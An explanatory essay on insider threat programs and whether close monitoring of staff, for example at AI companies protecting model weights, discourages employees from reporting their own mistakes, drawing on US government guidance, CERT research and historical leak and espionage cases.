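# Insider threat programs and their effect on staff reporting their own mistakes

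## Why a mistake and an attack can look the same

An insider threat is the potential for someone with authorized access to an organization to harm it, on purpose or by accident. An insider threat program is the staff, rules and tools an organization uses to deter, detect and respond to that harm. President Obama's 2011 executive order requires US federal agencies with access to classified information to run one. The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) sets out the 26 minimum standards for agencies. Contractors who hold classified information must also run programs, and other companies do so by choice. Much of the work is watching employees for signs of theft, espionage and sabotage.

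Organizations with insider threat programs also depend on employees to admit mistakes that nobody else has noticed. Critics argue that surveillance and suspicion stop people from doing so, and that watching staff more closely can leave an organization less secure. This argument is particularly relevant to AI companies. Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, are among their most valuable assets, and anyone who copies the weights can run the model. The companies therefore have good reason both to watch the people who have access to the weights and to want to hear at once when one of them makes a mistake.

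### A checkpoint in the wrong place

Suppose an engineer at an AI company is working late to set up a test. She needs a checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's weights from one point in its training, and she types a command to copy it to her team's storage. An old setting on her machine sends the files outside the approved boundary, the set of systems where the company allows weights to be stored. The transfer finishes shortly before midnight and she goes home. In the morning she does not find the files where she expected and realizes what she has done, but nobody else has noticed.

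The company's logs record her account, her device, the time, the files she read, their size, the destination, and the completed transfer. If the company also monitors activity on her laptop, it may have the exact command she typed. These records would show an investigator where the weights went but almost nothing about why.

Only the engineer knows that she meant to use another location, made no other copies, told nobody about this one, and did not learn of the error until the morning. An investigator could later confirm parts of her account, because the old setting is in a dated file, but no record shows what she intended. A thief with the same job and access could have typed the same command on the same busy evening and produced the same lines in the log.

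Her evening also matches several published warning signs. The indicators in the National Insider Threat Task Force's *Protect Your Organization from the Inside Out* (2024), a guide for organizations of all sizes, include working odd hours without approval, removing proprietary information and unnecessarily copying large volumes of material. *The Insider Threat*, an FBI brochure for managers, has much the same list but adds "notable enthusiasm for overtime work". The Task Force cautions that an employee may show every one of its indicators and be doing nothing illegal, and the FBI cautions that most people who show such signs will never commit a crime.

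Interpreting a download can depend on facts outside the log, as one FBI case shows. David Yen Lee admitted to downloading trade secrets from his employer's secured computer system over several months. He had accepted a job with a competitor in China on February 27, 2009, and did not resign until March 16. An analyst who didn't know about the job offer would have seen only a list of files and dates.

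The usual way to tell a mistake from an attack is to look at the context. The National Insider Threat Task Force suggests asking whether a large download falls within the employee's role, and whether someone in the building at a strange hour has a legitimate work reason to be there. These questions are of limited help in the engineer's case. Copying checkpoints is part of her job, and the test gave her a real reason to stay late, but both would be equally true of a thief on her team. Only the destination is out of place, and it would be wrong in either case. An outsider could also have stolen her password. Rex Booth, the security chief of the software company SailPoint, told SecureWorld for *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) that it is "incredibly difficult" to tell malice, a simple mistake and a compromised account apart when the credentials are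 legitimate.

### What the company gains if she speaks up

If the engineer reports the copy that morning, the company can delete it and close off the location after about nine hours of exposure instead of weeks or months. It can check the access records, while they still exist, to see whether anyone opened the files. Speed matters because deleting the misplaced copy does not undo the loss if an outsider has already copied the files. The company also learns that its controls failed to block the transfer, and it can correct the old setting before a colleague makes the same mistake.

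If she says nothing, she can either leave the copy where it is or quietly delete it, and both are bad for the company. Deleting it may feel responsible, but an investigator who later comes across the logs will find a large late-night transfer to an outside location, followed by a deletion the next morning, which looks much more like theft than the original error did. The hole in the boundary also stays open.

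A prompt report gives investigators an account with details they can check while checking is easy. It does not prove innocence, since a thief who expected to be discovered might also claim to have made a mistake.

The order of events also matters. Suppose a trigger, a preset rule that alerts an analyst when a user's activity matches it, had gone off during the night. The people handling the case would already be suspicious, and they might take the engineer's account for an excuse or not ask for it at all. The FBI advises companies that believe an employee is stealing secrets to seek help from counterintelligence experts and not to let the employee know. That is sensible advice for dealing with a real spy, but following it here would mean that nobody speaks to the engineer, the one person who can explain the transfer.

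Honest errors of roughly this kind happen at AI companies. In March 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, accidentally published around 500,000 lines of source code for its programming tool Claude Code. Fortune (2026) reported that days earlier the company had left close to 3,000 files open to the public, including a draft announcement of an unreleased model. A spokesperson attributed the code leak to human error in packaging a release and said it was not a security breach. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, blamed a manual step that the team should have automated better, and wrote that such a mistake is "never an individual's fault", according to ITPro. Unlike the engineer's case, the leak exposed code rather than weights, and it happened in public, where anyone could find it. For at least a few hours, the engineer's company can learn what happened only from her.

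### Accidents count as insider threats

Under the most widely used definitions, an insider threat program also covers honest errors. Much of the field's vocabulary comes from CERT, a group at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute that has collected insider cases since 2001. Its early work dealt with deliberate harm. According to the third edition of its guide, the first edition, published in 2005, described twelve practices that would have prevented or detected malicious activity in 150 real cases.

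The scope has since widened. The seventh edition of the *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021) defines insider threat as the potential for someone who has or had authorized access to an organization's critical assets to use that access, "either maliciously or unintentionally", in a way that could negatively affect the organization. The engineer fits this definition because she had authorized access, a checkpoint is a critical asset by any reasonable standard, and her copy could have done damage. Since the definition requires only that harm could occur, she fits it even if nobody ever opened the files. CERT also now uses the name "insider risk management program" instead of "insider threat program".

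US government definitions are similar. The National Insider Threat Task Force and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which advises operators of critical infrastructure, both refer to harm that an insider does "wittingly or unwittingly". CISA's *Defining Insider Threats* divides unintentional threats into negligence, where people know the rules and choose to ignore them, and accidents, such as mistyping an email address and sending a sensitive document to a competitor. CISA accepts that no organization can prevent accidents completely. By her own account, the engineer had an accident. If she had clicked past a warning on her screen, the same copy would look more like negligence.

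A person can fall within the definition without being accused of anything. The cases that Gardner and colleagues describe include a tired bank teller who fell asleep at the keyboard and transferred millions of dollars, and a group of programmers who rushed to finish a magazine promotion and exposed the personal data of about 12,000 people. Both appear in a chapter on stress, whose recommendations include manageable workloads and more time to plan. The chapter on training has a slightly different tone, listing multitasking and inattention to detail among the signs of negligent or reckless behavior that staff should learn to recognize.

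Some practitioners think the term "insider threat" has become too broad. The SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, listed nine scenarios that people file under it, including an employee who falls for a phishing email and a developer who accidentally leaves a flaw in a website's code. It argued that if all nine count, the term "stops having any real value", because it covers nearly every risk an organization has. The broad definition makes sense for prevention, because stolen weights and misplaced weights can end up in the same hands, and a control that blocks copies to unapproved locations stops both. It is more awkward for reporting, because an engineer's admission of a mistake may go to the office that hunts for spies.

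The wide definition includes accidents, but they are hard to study with CERT's data. CERT's repository holds over 3,000 incidents, which Gardner and colleagues describe as cases in which a court convicted the perpetrator or found the person liable. A mistake that an employee reported and a colleague fixed the same day would seldom reach court.

### Three kinds of report

Writers in this field often use "reporting" to mean different acts. A self-report is an employee's voluntary account of their own mistake. Reporting a colleague means telling the organization about someone else's suspicious or worrying behavior. Whistleblowing means reporting wrongdoing by others or by the organization itself, sometimes to a regulator or the press.

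Official guidance covers reporting colleagues far more fully than reporting one's own mistakes. The FBI asks companies for "non-threatening, convenient ways for employees to report suspicions", and the National Insider Threat Task Force wants staff to have a quick and anonymous way to raise a potential insider threat. Neither document describes a route for someone in the engineer's position. Gardner and colleagues recommend a confidential channel for security issues in general, which could in principle take her report. They recommend it because it lets staff report suspicious events without fear and gets around "the cultural barrier against whistleblowing", a phrase that conflates two of the three acts.

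The differences affect which evidence is relevant. Someone who reports a colleague risks losing a friendship or seeming disloyal, so the research question is whether people will accuse others. A whistleblower risks retaliation from the employer, so the relevant evidence concerns legal protection and how organizations treat their accusers. The National Insider Threat Task Force requires agencies to build whistleblower protections into their programs, but these do little for an engineer who has no wrongdoing to expose and risks blame for her own mistake. Measuring how surveillance affects people like her would require knowing how many mistakes go unreported, and nobody has a count of mistakes that were never reported. The remedies also differ. Anonymity helps a person who is worried about a co-worker, but it is of little use to the engineer, because her name is already on the transfer and the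 company needs her help to clean up.

Three more terms help explain whether she reports her mistake. A chilling effect occurs when people hold back from permitted or desirable conduct because they fear the consequences. Here, the engineer would stay silent at a company that monitors her closely but would have spoken up at one that did not. A just culture is a policy of not punishing honest mistakes while still punishing recklessness and deliberate harm. Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that its members can admit errors and raise problems without punishment or humiliation. A company can announce a just culture quickly, but psychological safety depends on what the engineer has seen happen to colleagues who admitted mistakes. A just culture also requires someone to decide which mistakes were honest, and the logs may not show this.

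### Where the disagreement lies

Advocates of close monitoring argue that a company with assets this valuable cannot rely on anyone to be candid, and must record what insiders do in enough detail to catch the thief who will never come forward. Critics argue that monitoring combined with suspicion silences honest staff, so the company loses early warning of many ordinary mistakes in exchange for a small chance of catching a rare spy. Others accept monitoring but want to pair it with positive deterrence, which means lowering insider risk by treating staff fairly and supporting them. They expect that fewer people will then turn against the company and more will speak up.

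The three camps disagree about whether being watched reduces reporting, whether a program's analysts can tell a mistake from an attack, and whether a company can keep error reports separate from security investigations. Being watched could affect the engineer either way. She might say nothing because she fears an investigation, or own up sooner because she assumes her mistake will show up in the logs. If analysts can reliably recognize an honest error, she has little to fear from them and the critics' case is much weaker. But her colleagues will hear about it if analysts often get this wrong, and may become less willing to report their own mistakes. Keeping error reports separate depends partly on how the company sets up its reporting process. It could let her report to a team that repairs storage systems and does not investigate people, but it could hardly promise not to tell its own security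 staff about a stray copy of its model weights.

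## How insider threat programs work

The US wrote its rules for insider threat programs after the website WikiLeaks published a huge collection of military reports and diplomatic cables in 2010. Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst, had copied them from a classified network. Manning had authorized access, so defenses against outside hackers did nothing to prevent the leak. In October 2011 President Obama signed Executive Order 13587, which appears in the National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents*. The order created the Task Force, led jointly by the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence, and gave it a year to write binding minimum standards for the whole executive branch.

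The White House issued the standards in November 2012. They cover six areas: the senior official in charge, the program's staff, employee training, access to information, network monitoring, and analysis and response. Agencies have considerable freedom in how they comply. A small program may be one manager and a working group who bring paper files to a meeting, while a large one may have dozens of officers. The National Insider Threat Task Force had assessed the progress of more than 97 agencies by the time it published its 2024 guide. The guide therefore combines the standards' requirements with "best practices", which some agencies follow and others may copy.

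The National Counterintelligence and Security Center, which publishes the guide, lists the 2011 order and the 2012 standards among the core documents of the National Insider Threat Task Force, which scheduled training for program staff in 2026. Defense One (2025) reported that the Director of National Intelligence's office was considering cutting back the center. Federal agencies have continued to issue guidance for organizations outside government. A letter from DCSA (2026), the Pentagon agency that oversees contractors' security, sets training requirements for the officials who run contractors' insider threat programs. In January 2026 CISA published advice for critical infrastructure operators on assembling an insider threat team from several departments. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases New Guidance on Assembling Multi-Disciplinary Insider Threat Management Teams* (2026) describes the advice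 as relevant well beyond those operators.

### What the software records

An AI company that holds no classified information does not have to follow the federal standards. But suppose the company in the earlier example, whose engineer accidentally copied a checkpoint to the wrong place, decided to adopt them. It would install monitoring software on every device that could reach the model weights. Under the federal rules for classified networks, this software must be able to do five things:

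- record keystrokes
- capture the full content of applications, including emails and chats
- take images of the screen
- shadow files, which means keeping track of a document even after someone renames or moves it
- alert an analyst when a user's activity matches a trigger

The official definition of user-activity monitoring, which the National Insider Threat Task Force quotes, covers the "actions and activities of an individual, at any time, on any device" that accesses government information. Some programs go further and let analysts watch a user's screen almost live.

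Agencies also keep ordinary audit logs, which list events such as a user signing in, opening or deleting a file, printing a document, uploading data or gaining new privileges. The Task Force warns that people often confuse auditing with monitoring, and that auditing is not an adequate substitute.

In the engineer's case, the log records only the transfer. User-activity monitoring would also record her exact command, what was on her screen, and any message she sent a colleague about the test. The next morning, it might capture her searching for the files where she had meant to put them, which would support her story. It would also capture everything else she typed that day, including anything about her health or her manager.

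Federal employees with security clearances sign an agreement acknowledging that their agency may monitor their activity and use it against them in criminal, security or administrative proceedings, and a banner on the network repeats the warning. However, they do not know what the analysts are looking for. The Task Force recommends that agencies classify their monitoring plans and, ideally, let only a few people know all the details. It advises agencies to be particularly careful to keep the plans from the IT department, whose administrators have the widest access and should face extra monitoring themselves.

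Keeping the triggers secret makes sense, since a thief who knew them could avoid setting them off. But it also means that an employee who has made a mistake cannot tell, before reporting it, whether an analyst is already looking at her file.

### From trigger to hub

At the engineer's company, a simple trigger might raise an alert whenever someone sends more than a certain volume of files outside the approved boundary at night. The National Insider Threat Task Force wants every trigger to have a rational connection to insider threats and recommends that lawyers review the triggers. More advanced programs also use statistics to refine their triggers and drop those that collect a lot of data but are of little use.

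When the engineer's transfer matches the trigger, an alert goes to an analyst. In a busy program, software may rank alerts so that analysts see the most alarming ones first. The analyst first triages the alert, checking that the information is correct and clarifying what happened.

The Task Force expects program staff to examine "seemingly innocuous events" from a counterintelligence and security perspective, looking for signs of an adversary. It also wants them to have training in unconscious bias. Both are reasonable for people whose job is to find spies, but the analyst who opens the engineer's alert will be better prepared to recognize a thief than an outdated setting.

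Analysts usually work in a hub, a central office that combines information from across the organization. Besides alerts, the hub receives tips from colleagues and referrals from other departments, which refer a case when what they know about someone reaches an agreed threshold. Programs use a hub because a midnight transfer may mean little by itself but much more alongside a recent resignation, a large debt or an unreported trip abroad. Mature programs try to have departments send their records automatically, so analysts don't have to request them each time.

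The range of records is wide:

| Where the records come from | What they include |
|---|---|
| Security and counterintelligence offices | Personnel security files, polygraph reports, building access records, security violation files, travel records, reports of foreign contacts, financial disclosures |
| Computer security staff | Usernames and aliases, levels of access, audit data, print logs, unauthorized use of removable media |
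| Human resources | Personnel, payroll and disciplinary files, job descriptions, performance evaluations, complaints about lateness, wage garnishments, substance abuse and mental health records, equal opportunity complaints |
| Outside databases that some programs use | Border crossings, arrests, bankruptcies, credit reports, some social media |

The 2012 standards required access to security violation and disciplinary files. The 2024 guide's list of useful personnel records also includes mental health records and equal opportunity complaints, which the 2012 standards did not mention. The list does not explain what an analyst should conclude from a discrimination complaint or treatment for depression.

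These records can clear people as well as incriminate them. The Task Force points out that basic facts from human resources, such as a person's job title, may explain an apparent anomaly and save time. The engineer's job description would help her, but her security violation file could count against her. If she had admitted a smaller mistake the year before and the company had recorded it as a violation, the analyst would now see it next to the midnight transfer. The federal list of required records does not separate self-reported violations from those that someone else discovered.

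### When an office refuses to share

Some offices have good reasons not to share their files. An inspector general investigates wrongdoing within an agency and depends on people being willing to report it. An employee assistance program offers staff confidential counseling for problems such as debt, divorce or drinking. The minimum standards require agencies to have written procedures for requesting especially sensitive material, and the request may have to come from the senior official in charge of the insider threat program.

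If the inspector general or the assistance program still refuses, a higher-level official may make the final decision. According to the National Insider Threat Task Force, a number of programs have designated such an official. This is a best practice but not a requirement, and the official must still obey privacy law. At an agency with this arrangement, a counselor cannot promise an employee that the counselor's refusal will be final.

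The Task Force also advises agencies to tell their staff that programs are "designed to monitor and detect anomalous behavior, not to monitor people". This is partly true, since triggers apply to everyone on the network and program staff who follow the guidance do not begin by picking out someone they dislike. The guide also describes safeguards, including limits on who may see the data, reviews by officials outside the program, and checks on the analysts' activity.

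The statement is hard to accept as a description of the whole process, though. An employee's behavior may first attract attention, but the rest of the work is about the person. The official definition of user-activity monitoring refers to an individual's actions. An agency must publish a notice under the Privacy Act before it keeps insider threat records that identify employees, and that law applies to records an agency retrieves by a person's name or other identifier. Once an alert reaches the hub, the analyst looks up the employee's evaluations, finances and complaints.

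### Inquiry, referral and closure

If the alert still looks worrying after triage, the program may open a preliminary inquiry. Its own staff may conduct the inquiry or pass it to trained investigators. Either way, the inquiry must follow written procedures that protect the employee's privacy, whistleblowers' rights and any evidence a prosecutor might need.

Unlike the team that runs the storage system, federal investigators usually begin an interview at this stage with a Garrity warning, named after a 1967 Supreme Court case. They tell the employee that the interview is voluntary and that nobody will discipline her solely for refusing to answer. They add that her silence may be considered in an administrative case, and that anything she says may become evidence in a criminal or administrative one. The warning protects her legal rights, but it also makes an honest account of a mistake sound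 like a confession.

If the inquiry finds any indication that classified information has gone or may have gone to a foreign power without authorization, the agency must tell the FBI immediately, under Section 811 of the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1995. The FBI has tools that the agency may lack, including surveillance teams and secret warrants. Lesser matters go to offices within the agency, such as security, human resources, the inspector general or employee assistance. If the explanation holds up, the program can close the case. The program would probably close a case like the engineer's accident or refer it internally, provided the investigators believed her.

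A case stays on record after it is closed. Programs must document every matter they receive and what they did about it, and most set deadlines to prevent long delays. The National Insider Threat Task Force describes the case files as a valuable source of context for behavior that the hub has reviewed before. Some programs set a date for deleting sensitive information that they have not linked to an insider threat. Until then, the next analyst to receive an alert about the engineer may find the earlier inquiry into her.

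### CERT's advice to employers

Private employers can also use CERT's guide, which is for organizations of every kind. Its seventh edition, by Gardner and colleagues, sets out 22 practices. The largest group is technical controls, such as strong passwords, limits on administrators' accounts and remote access, separation of duties, secure backups, and barriers to data leaving the organization. Others cover how the organization is run, including listing its most important assets, setting up a formal program, training staff, and handling departures. One is to offer positive incentives, and another is for managers to reduce stress and mistakes. Four are mainly about watching people: responding to suspicious behavior from the hiring stage onward, anticipating trouble at work, combining monitoring data from many sources, and establishing what normal behavior looks like.

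CERT's behavioral indicators come from its study of past cases. Repeated policy violations correlate with sabotage, and disruptive behavior correlates with both sabotage and workplace violence. Financial difficulty and sudden, unexplained changes in finances correlate with fraud. Poor job performance correlates with sabotage and intellectual property theft. Human resources can use these findings to draw up a watch list for certain program members, so they know whose logs to review.

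In one of the guide's cases, a salesman kept neglecting to update his company's customer-tracking system, and the company cut his pay by $2,500. He became resentful, found a job with a competitor and downloaded customer records before leaving. Gardner and colleagues argue that the company should have put him on a watch list when it warned him about his performance or when it cut his pay. Extra monitoring might have caught the theft. The guide also recommends closer monitoring of anyone with an "impending or ongoing personnel issue", subject to law and company policy. An employee facing discipline for an honest mistake would meet that description.

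To establish what behavior is normal, the organization records people's usual hours, files and systems over a period long enough to include busy seasons, and then looks for departures from the pattern. It can also compare employees with others in the same job. In the months before he left for a competitor, one research chemist downloaded 15 times as much as the next most active user. In another case, a financial analyst came in every Sunday and copied 20,000 mortgage applicants' records to a flash drive. His employer noticed the odd hours but took him for a hard worker, and over two years he copied and sold more than two million records. The engineer was also at work at an odd hour, and a security team that had studied the analyst's case might hesitate to give her the benefit of the doubt.

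CERT recommends 40 data sources, 25 technical and 15 non-technical. Some overlap with the federal list, but CERT is more explicit about what analysts might look for in them. Chat and email logs can give insight into "concerning personality traits". Records of policy violations may reveal malicious activity, or may "point to rule breakers who might be more likely to commit malicious actions". Disciplinary records can identify problem employees who may merit closer monitoring. If a company files admitted mistakes in any of these records, an employee who admits one can look like a greater risk.

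Gardner and colleagues list damage to innocent people's careers among the pitfalls of insider threat programs. They warn that an allegation of insider activity "can never be fully retracted", because those who heard it will remember it even after an inquiry clears the suspect. They therefore recommend that only people with a legitimate need know about an inquiry. If investigators want one accountant's login records, they should request the logs for the whole department and another team, so that neither the suspect nor the owner of the data guesses who is under suspicion. Random audits give useful cover for such requests. This secrecy spares an innocent employee from gossip, but it also delays asking her what happened.

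The chapter on stress treats mistakes largely as a product of working conditions. In one case, staff hurried to send a filing cabinet to a prison workshop for repair without checking the drawers, and an inmate found two dozen pages of classified material inside. The chapter attributes this and similar errors to stress, carelessness or ignorance of the rules. It advises employers to measure useful results instead of sheer output, let people concentrate on one task at a time, and check regularly that workloads match people's skills and resources. It also suggests time off, games and massages. It acknowledges that employers will have to weigh these measures against lost productivity and that stress across a whole workforce is hard to measure.

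The next chapter, on training, lists multitasking among the signs of negligent or reckless behavior, along with inattention to detail, a high tolerance for risk, and sharing large amounts of personal or proprietary information on social media. It includes multitasking because people who do it may make more mistakes, which is plausible. But the stress chapter treats multitasking as a problem for the employer to fix, while this one treats it as a characteristic for colleagues to notice in each other.

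The training chapter tells security staff who find a problem in someone's workspace to raise it privately and in a "calm, nonthreatening manner", and it suggests small rewards for good security habits. But it also tells employers to warn staff that the organization will deal "harshly" with compromises of its information. The warning comes in a passage about people who think the work they produce belongs to them, so it may be aimed at deliberate theft. However, it makes no exception for accidents, and an engineer who has just found her checkpoint in the wrong place could easily think it applies to her.

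Her explanation might not help her much either. Suppose she tells her manager that she was working on three jobs at once that evening and did not check the destination. A manager who followed the stress chapter would ask whether she had too much to do. One who remembered the training chapter could treat both the multitasking and the failure to check as signs of negligence.

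## The case for close monitoring

People who favor close monitoring can accept the engineer's whole account of her evening. They worry about a colleague who types the same command on purpose and won't report it. Others on the team may notice something odd and keep quiet, and the company cannot get the weights back once a rival has them. Supporters therefore want a record that does not depend on anyone choosing to report.

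### People who will not come forward

Much of this argument comes from *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, by the nuclear security scholars Bunn and Sagan (2014). The guide collects past failures and draws lessons for nuclear sites from spy agencies, armies, banks and the gambling industry. They write that an insider carried out or helped with every nuclear theft whose circumstances are known.

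Screening people before hiring them does not solve the problem, because people change. Leonid Smirnov was a trusted, longtime employee at a Russian nuclear site when he stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 1992. In the vast majority of documented cases, the person was no threat at first and became one over time, according to *Insider Threat Mitigation for U.S. Critical Infrastructure Entities*, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's guidelines for organizations such as power companies and hospitals.

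Even a loyal employee may be unable to speak up. The vault of the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland opened only if two managers worked together, so in 2004 thieves kidnapped the families of two managers and stole £26 million.

Determined insiders can also learn how to avoid detection. Robert Hanssen, an FBI analyst who spied for Russia, searched the bureau's internal database for his own name to see whether anyone was investigating him. Bunn and Sagan conclude that the people who know most about an organization's defenses need especially strict monitoring, and that managers should not rely too much on any one defense. A log can record a search like Hanssen's, and a reviewer might have asked why an analyst was looking himself up. Still, a program is more likely to catch thieves who know less about it than Hanssen did.

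### Warnings that went no further

Co-workers might expose a thief who stays silent, but supporters of monitoring point to cases in which co-workers saw a great deal and the warning never reached anyone who could act on it.

The FBI arrested Jack Teixeira, a computer specialist in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, in April 2023 for posting classified documents on the chat platform Discord. The Department of the Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023) describes four occasions, between the summer of 2022 and January 2023, when people in his unit noticed him taking an interest in intelligence he did not need for his job. On one occasion he was writing on a sticky note and was told to shred it, but nobody checked what he had written or whether he shredded it. Supervisors twice ordered him to stop, and when the squadron finally told security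 officials, it played down most of what it knew.

The Inspector General concluded that three people had deliberately failed to report their concerns, and that a report from any of them might have shortened the leak by several months. A report would probably not have prevented the leak, since the FBI believes that Teixeira began posting as early as February 2022, before the first of the four incidents. The case also gives critics of these programs some support, because members of the unit kept quiet for fear that security officials might "overreact". Supporters of monitoring can reply that software avoids this problem. Teixeira was unsupervised for hours on the night shift and nobody monitored what he printed, so a printing log could have alerted security without anyone having to inform on a co-worker.

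The 2009 shooting at Fort Hood, Texas, is harder for supporters of close monitoring to use. Nidal Hasan, an Army psychiatrist, killed 13 people. For years he had defended suicide bombers in front of colleagues and superiors, yet his written evaluations were all positive. Bunn and Sagan, drawing on work by the political scientist Amy Zegart, explain why nobody at his previous post, the Walter Reed hospital, took action. Removing an officer was slow and laborious, the Army wanted to keep psychiatrists, some officers feared that disciplining a Muslim for his political statements would look discriminatory, and Hasan was about to move to another base anyway.

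An FBI-led task force in San Diego had obtained Hasan's emails to a foreign terrorist and wanted an investigation. The Washington office in charge of the matter read his evaluations, interviewed nobody, and decided that the emails were research. It misread them because it did not know what his colleagues knew. Hasan's case shows that people can ignore blatant warnings for years, but it does not show that more monitoring would have saved anyone.

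Co-workers may also stay silent because they see an innocent explanation. *Improving Supervisor and Coworker Reporting of Information of Security Concern* (Wood and Marshall-Mies, 2003) describes the case of Jerry Whitworth, a member of a Navy spy ring. His colleagues saw him copying a sensitive communications line without authorization, saw classified papers in his locker, and knew he took such papers home. They assumed he was keeping up with his work. Their silence let the ring continue, but the case doesn't show how many other sailors took papers home only to keep up with their work.

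Larger studies have similar limits. Bunn and Sagan cite research from the Software Engineering Institute on sabotage of computer systems, in which 97 percent of the saboteurs had already worried a supervisor or co-worker. The study covered only people who committed sabotage, so it does not show how many employees cause the same worry and never do harm.

In *Personnel Security Underreporting* (2019), Dickerhoof, Zimmerman and colleagues tried to measure directly how often serious events go unreported. They work for or with PERSEREC, the Pentagon's research center on personnel security. They took serious events, such as arrests, criminal investigations and failed drug tests, from other military databases and looked for a matching report in the system that tracks security clearances. Between 65 and 99 percent of the events had no matching report, depending on the kind of event and how strictly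 they defined a match. Of about 65,000 positive drug tests, at least 91 percent had no matching report within six months.

These figures are weak evidence about reluctant co-workers, because the military sends every positive drug test to the person's command. In those cases the commander already knew, but the security system had no record. Dickerhoof and colleagues could not tell whether commanders had dealt with the problem themselves, or whether the missing reports led to any harm to national security. They recommend studying whether the databases could automatically send the security system events that plainly require a report, without relying on human discretion. Automatic reporting fits the case for monitoring well because it takes the decision away from people who may prefer not to make trouble.

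Employees do sometimes speak up, however. A co-worker exposed Jonathan Pollard, a Navy analyst who spied for Israel, by reporting that he had carried a package of top secret material out to a car on a Friday afternoon. Security managers also told Wood and Marshall-Mies that they receive self-reports most often, followed by a few reports from supervisors and even fewer from co-workers. This was an estimate, and the self-reports could concern personal problems as well as mistakes. But it suggests that a company should not assume an engineer will hide her own error just because employees stay silent about colleagues. Supporters of monitoring would answer that they never doubted the engineer, and that her honesty does not help the company find an employee who is stealing.

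### Losses that nobody can reverse

Much of the argument for close monitoring depends on the value of what an insider might take. Casinos and diamond mines expect some theft by employees and can absorb it, but a nuclear site cannot. Bunn and Sagan write that once nuclear material has left the site it could be anywhere, and the remaining defenses amount to looking for a needle in a haystack.

Model weights resemble nuclear material in this respect. They are harder to protect in one way, because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place, whereas a careful inventory may reveal that uranium is missing. But stolen weights lose some of their value as better models appear, while uranium keeps its value to a bomb maker.

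A theft of CIA hacking tools left nothing visibly missing, and the agency did not realize for a year that it had lost anything. WikiLeaks announced in March 2017 that it had a collection of the tools. A CIA task force found that the stolen data had been on a system without user-activity monitoring or thorough server audits, according to parts of its report that Senator Ron Wyden later released in a letter. The task force also concluded, in a passage quoted by the NZ Herald, that if the thief had given the data to a hostile state and nobody had published it, "we might still be unaware of the loss".

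The agency also had ineffective controls on removable media and failed to act on warning signs about risky employees, according to SiliconANGLE, a technology news site. Better media controls might have stopped the copying, whereas monitoring might only have revealed it. When a loss can't be reversed, blocking the copying is better than recording it. Supporters of monitoring would want both, because insiders know where the barriers are, and because an agency that knows about a theft can at least stop relying on the stolen tools.

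The case for close monitoring can be made by comparing the damage it is expected to prevent with the damage it is expected to cause. Suppose, for illustration, that the theft of a company's weights would do 10,000 times as much damage as an ordinary unreported mistake, and that monitoring would prevent one such theft in a century. Each year of monitoring would then prevent, on average, as much damage as 100 unreported mistakes would do. Leaving aside the price of the program, the company would benefit as long as monitoring caused fewer than 100 additional mistakes a year to go unreported.

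But the calculation holds only if unreported mistakes are always minor, and the engineer's mistake put the weights themselves outside the boundary. If one unreported mistake in 1,000 let an outsider take the weights, the average loss from an unreported mistake would be about 11 times as large, and monitoring would stop being worthwhile once it deterred about nine reports a year instead of 100. Roger Johnston, a security specialist whom Bunn and Sagan quote, thinks that careless or complacent insiders are a greater threat than malicious ones, partly because they often help hostile outsiders unintentionally. A very large possible loss is therefore a reason to learn about mistakes as well as to catch thieves.

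### What honest staff might gain

Supporters of monitoring answer that the same tools also find mistakes. An alert on the engineer's transfer could reach an analyst before midnight, hours before the engineer knew anything was wrong. Monitoring can also find errors that staff never notice and so could never report. Bunn and Sagan observe that some security rules are so complicated that employees break them without meaning to. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center advises organizations to look for trends in frequent violations and close calls, which could lead them to a badly designed rule or an old setting on many machines. Whether a program finds more mistakes than it discourages staff from reporting is a separate question.

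An alert is useful only if someone looks into it. In 2012 three protesters, one of them an 82-year-old nun, broke into the Y-12 site in Tennessee, which stores enough uranium for thousands of nuclear weapons. They got past four fences and set off several detectors, but nobody responded until the protesters had been hammering on the wall of the storage building for some time. A new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the cameras that guards needed to check alarms had been broken for months.

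Computer monitoring can produce the same fatigue. *The Difference is Human* (Babie, 2023) warns that companies that start with technology bury analysts in alerts with too little context. Babie, who leads the insider threat team at GE Gas Power, would use colleagues' concerns to decide which alerts to examine first. Few people would give up the software, though, because it can count the devices attached to a computer more reliably than colleagues can. Peyman Kia, one of Babie's own examples, spied on Sweden for Russia and attached as many as 15 external devices to his work computer.

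Records might also protect an innocent person from suspicion. Teixeira's colleagues saw him writing on a sticky note and had no way of knowing what he wrote. With a record of the documents on his screen, they could have settled the question that day. Teixeira was guilty, but such a record would have cleared an innocent airman in his place.

One objection is that a record of what someone did can lead to an accusation without settling it. Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory, took highly classified information home. He said he wanted a backup to make consulting work easier after he left. Prosecutors charged him with stealing weapons designs to share with China, which they never proved, and the judge eventually apologized to him for his treatment. The dispute was about his purpose, which a list of files could not establish. Supporters can respond that a fuller record,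 including messages and searches, is better evidence of purpose than a list of files. That is plausible, but it also means that employees are best protected from false accusations when their employer collects much more information about everyone.

Monitoring might also get staff help before any harm occurs. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center wants programs to spot people in difficulty early and direct them to crisis support, financial counseling or other assistance. Wood and Marshall-Mies quote Jeffrey Carney, a convicted spy, who said from prison that a word to his supervisor "would have been enough to stop the process, at least for a while".

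Carney's remark is one man's view of his own crime, and he had an obvious reason to shift some of the blame to others. He also wanted a colleague to speak up, which is different from wanting software to read his messages. An employee in debt may hide the debt more carefully if the office offering counseling can also open an inquiry. The center replies that an insider threat program should usually arrange the response and leave others to carry it out. It adds that a company does not have to call the program "insider threat", and that staff will always see it as a security program if it is part of the security department.

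### Whether trust brings in more reports

The center goes further and sees a good program as a way to increase reporting. It calls employees and managers an organization's most effective "sensors", ahead of any monitoring software. In its view, people are more likely to come forward when leaders have decided what to report, whom to tell, how widely the information will be shared, and how the organization will protect employees' privacy and reputations.

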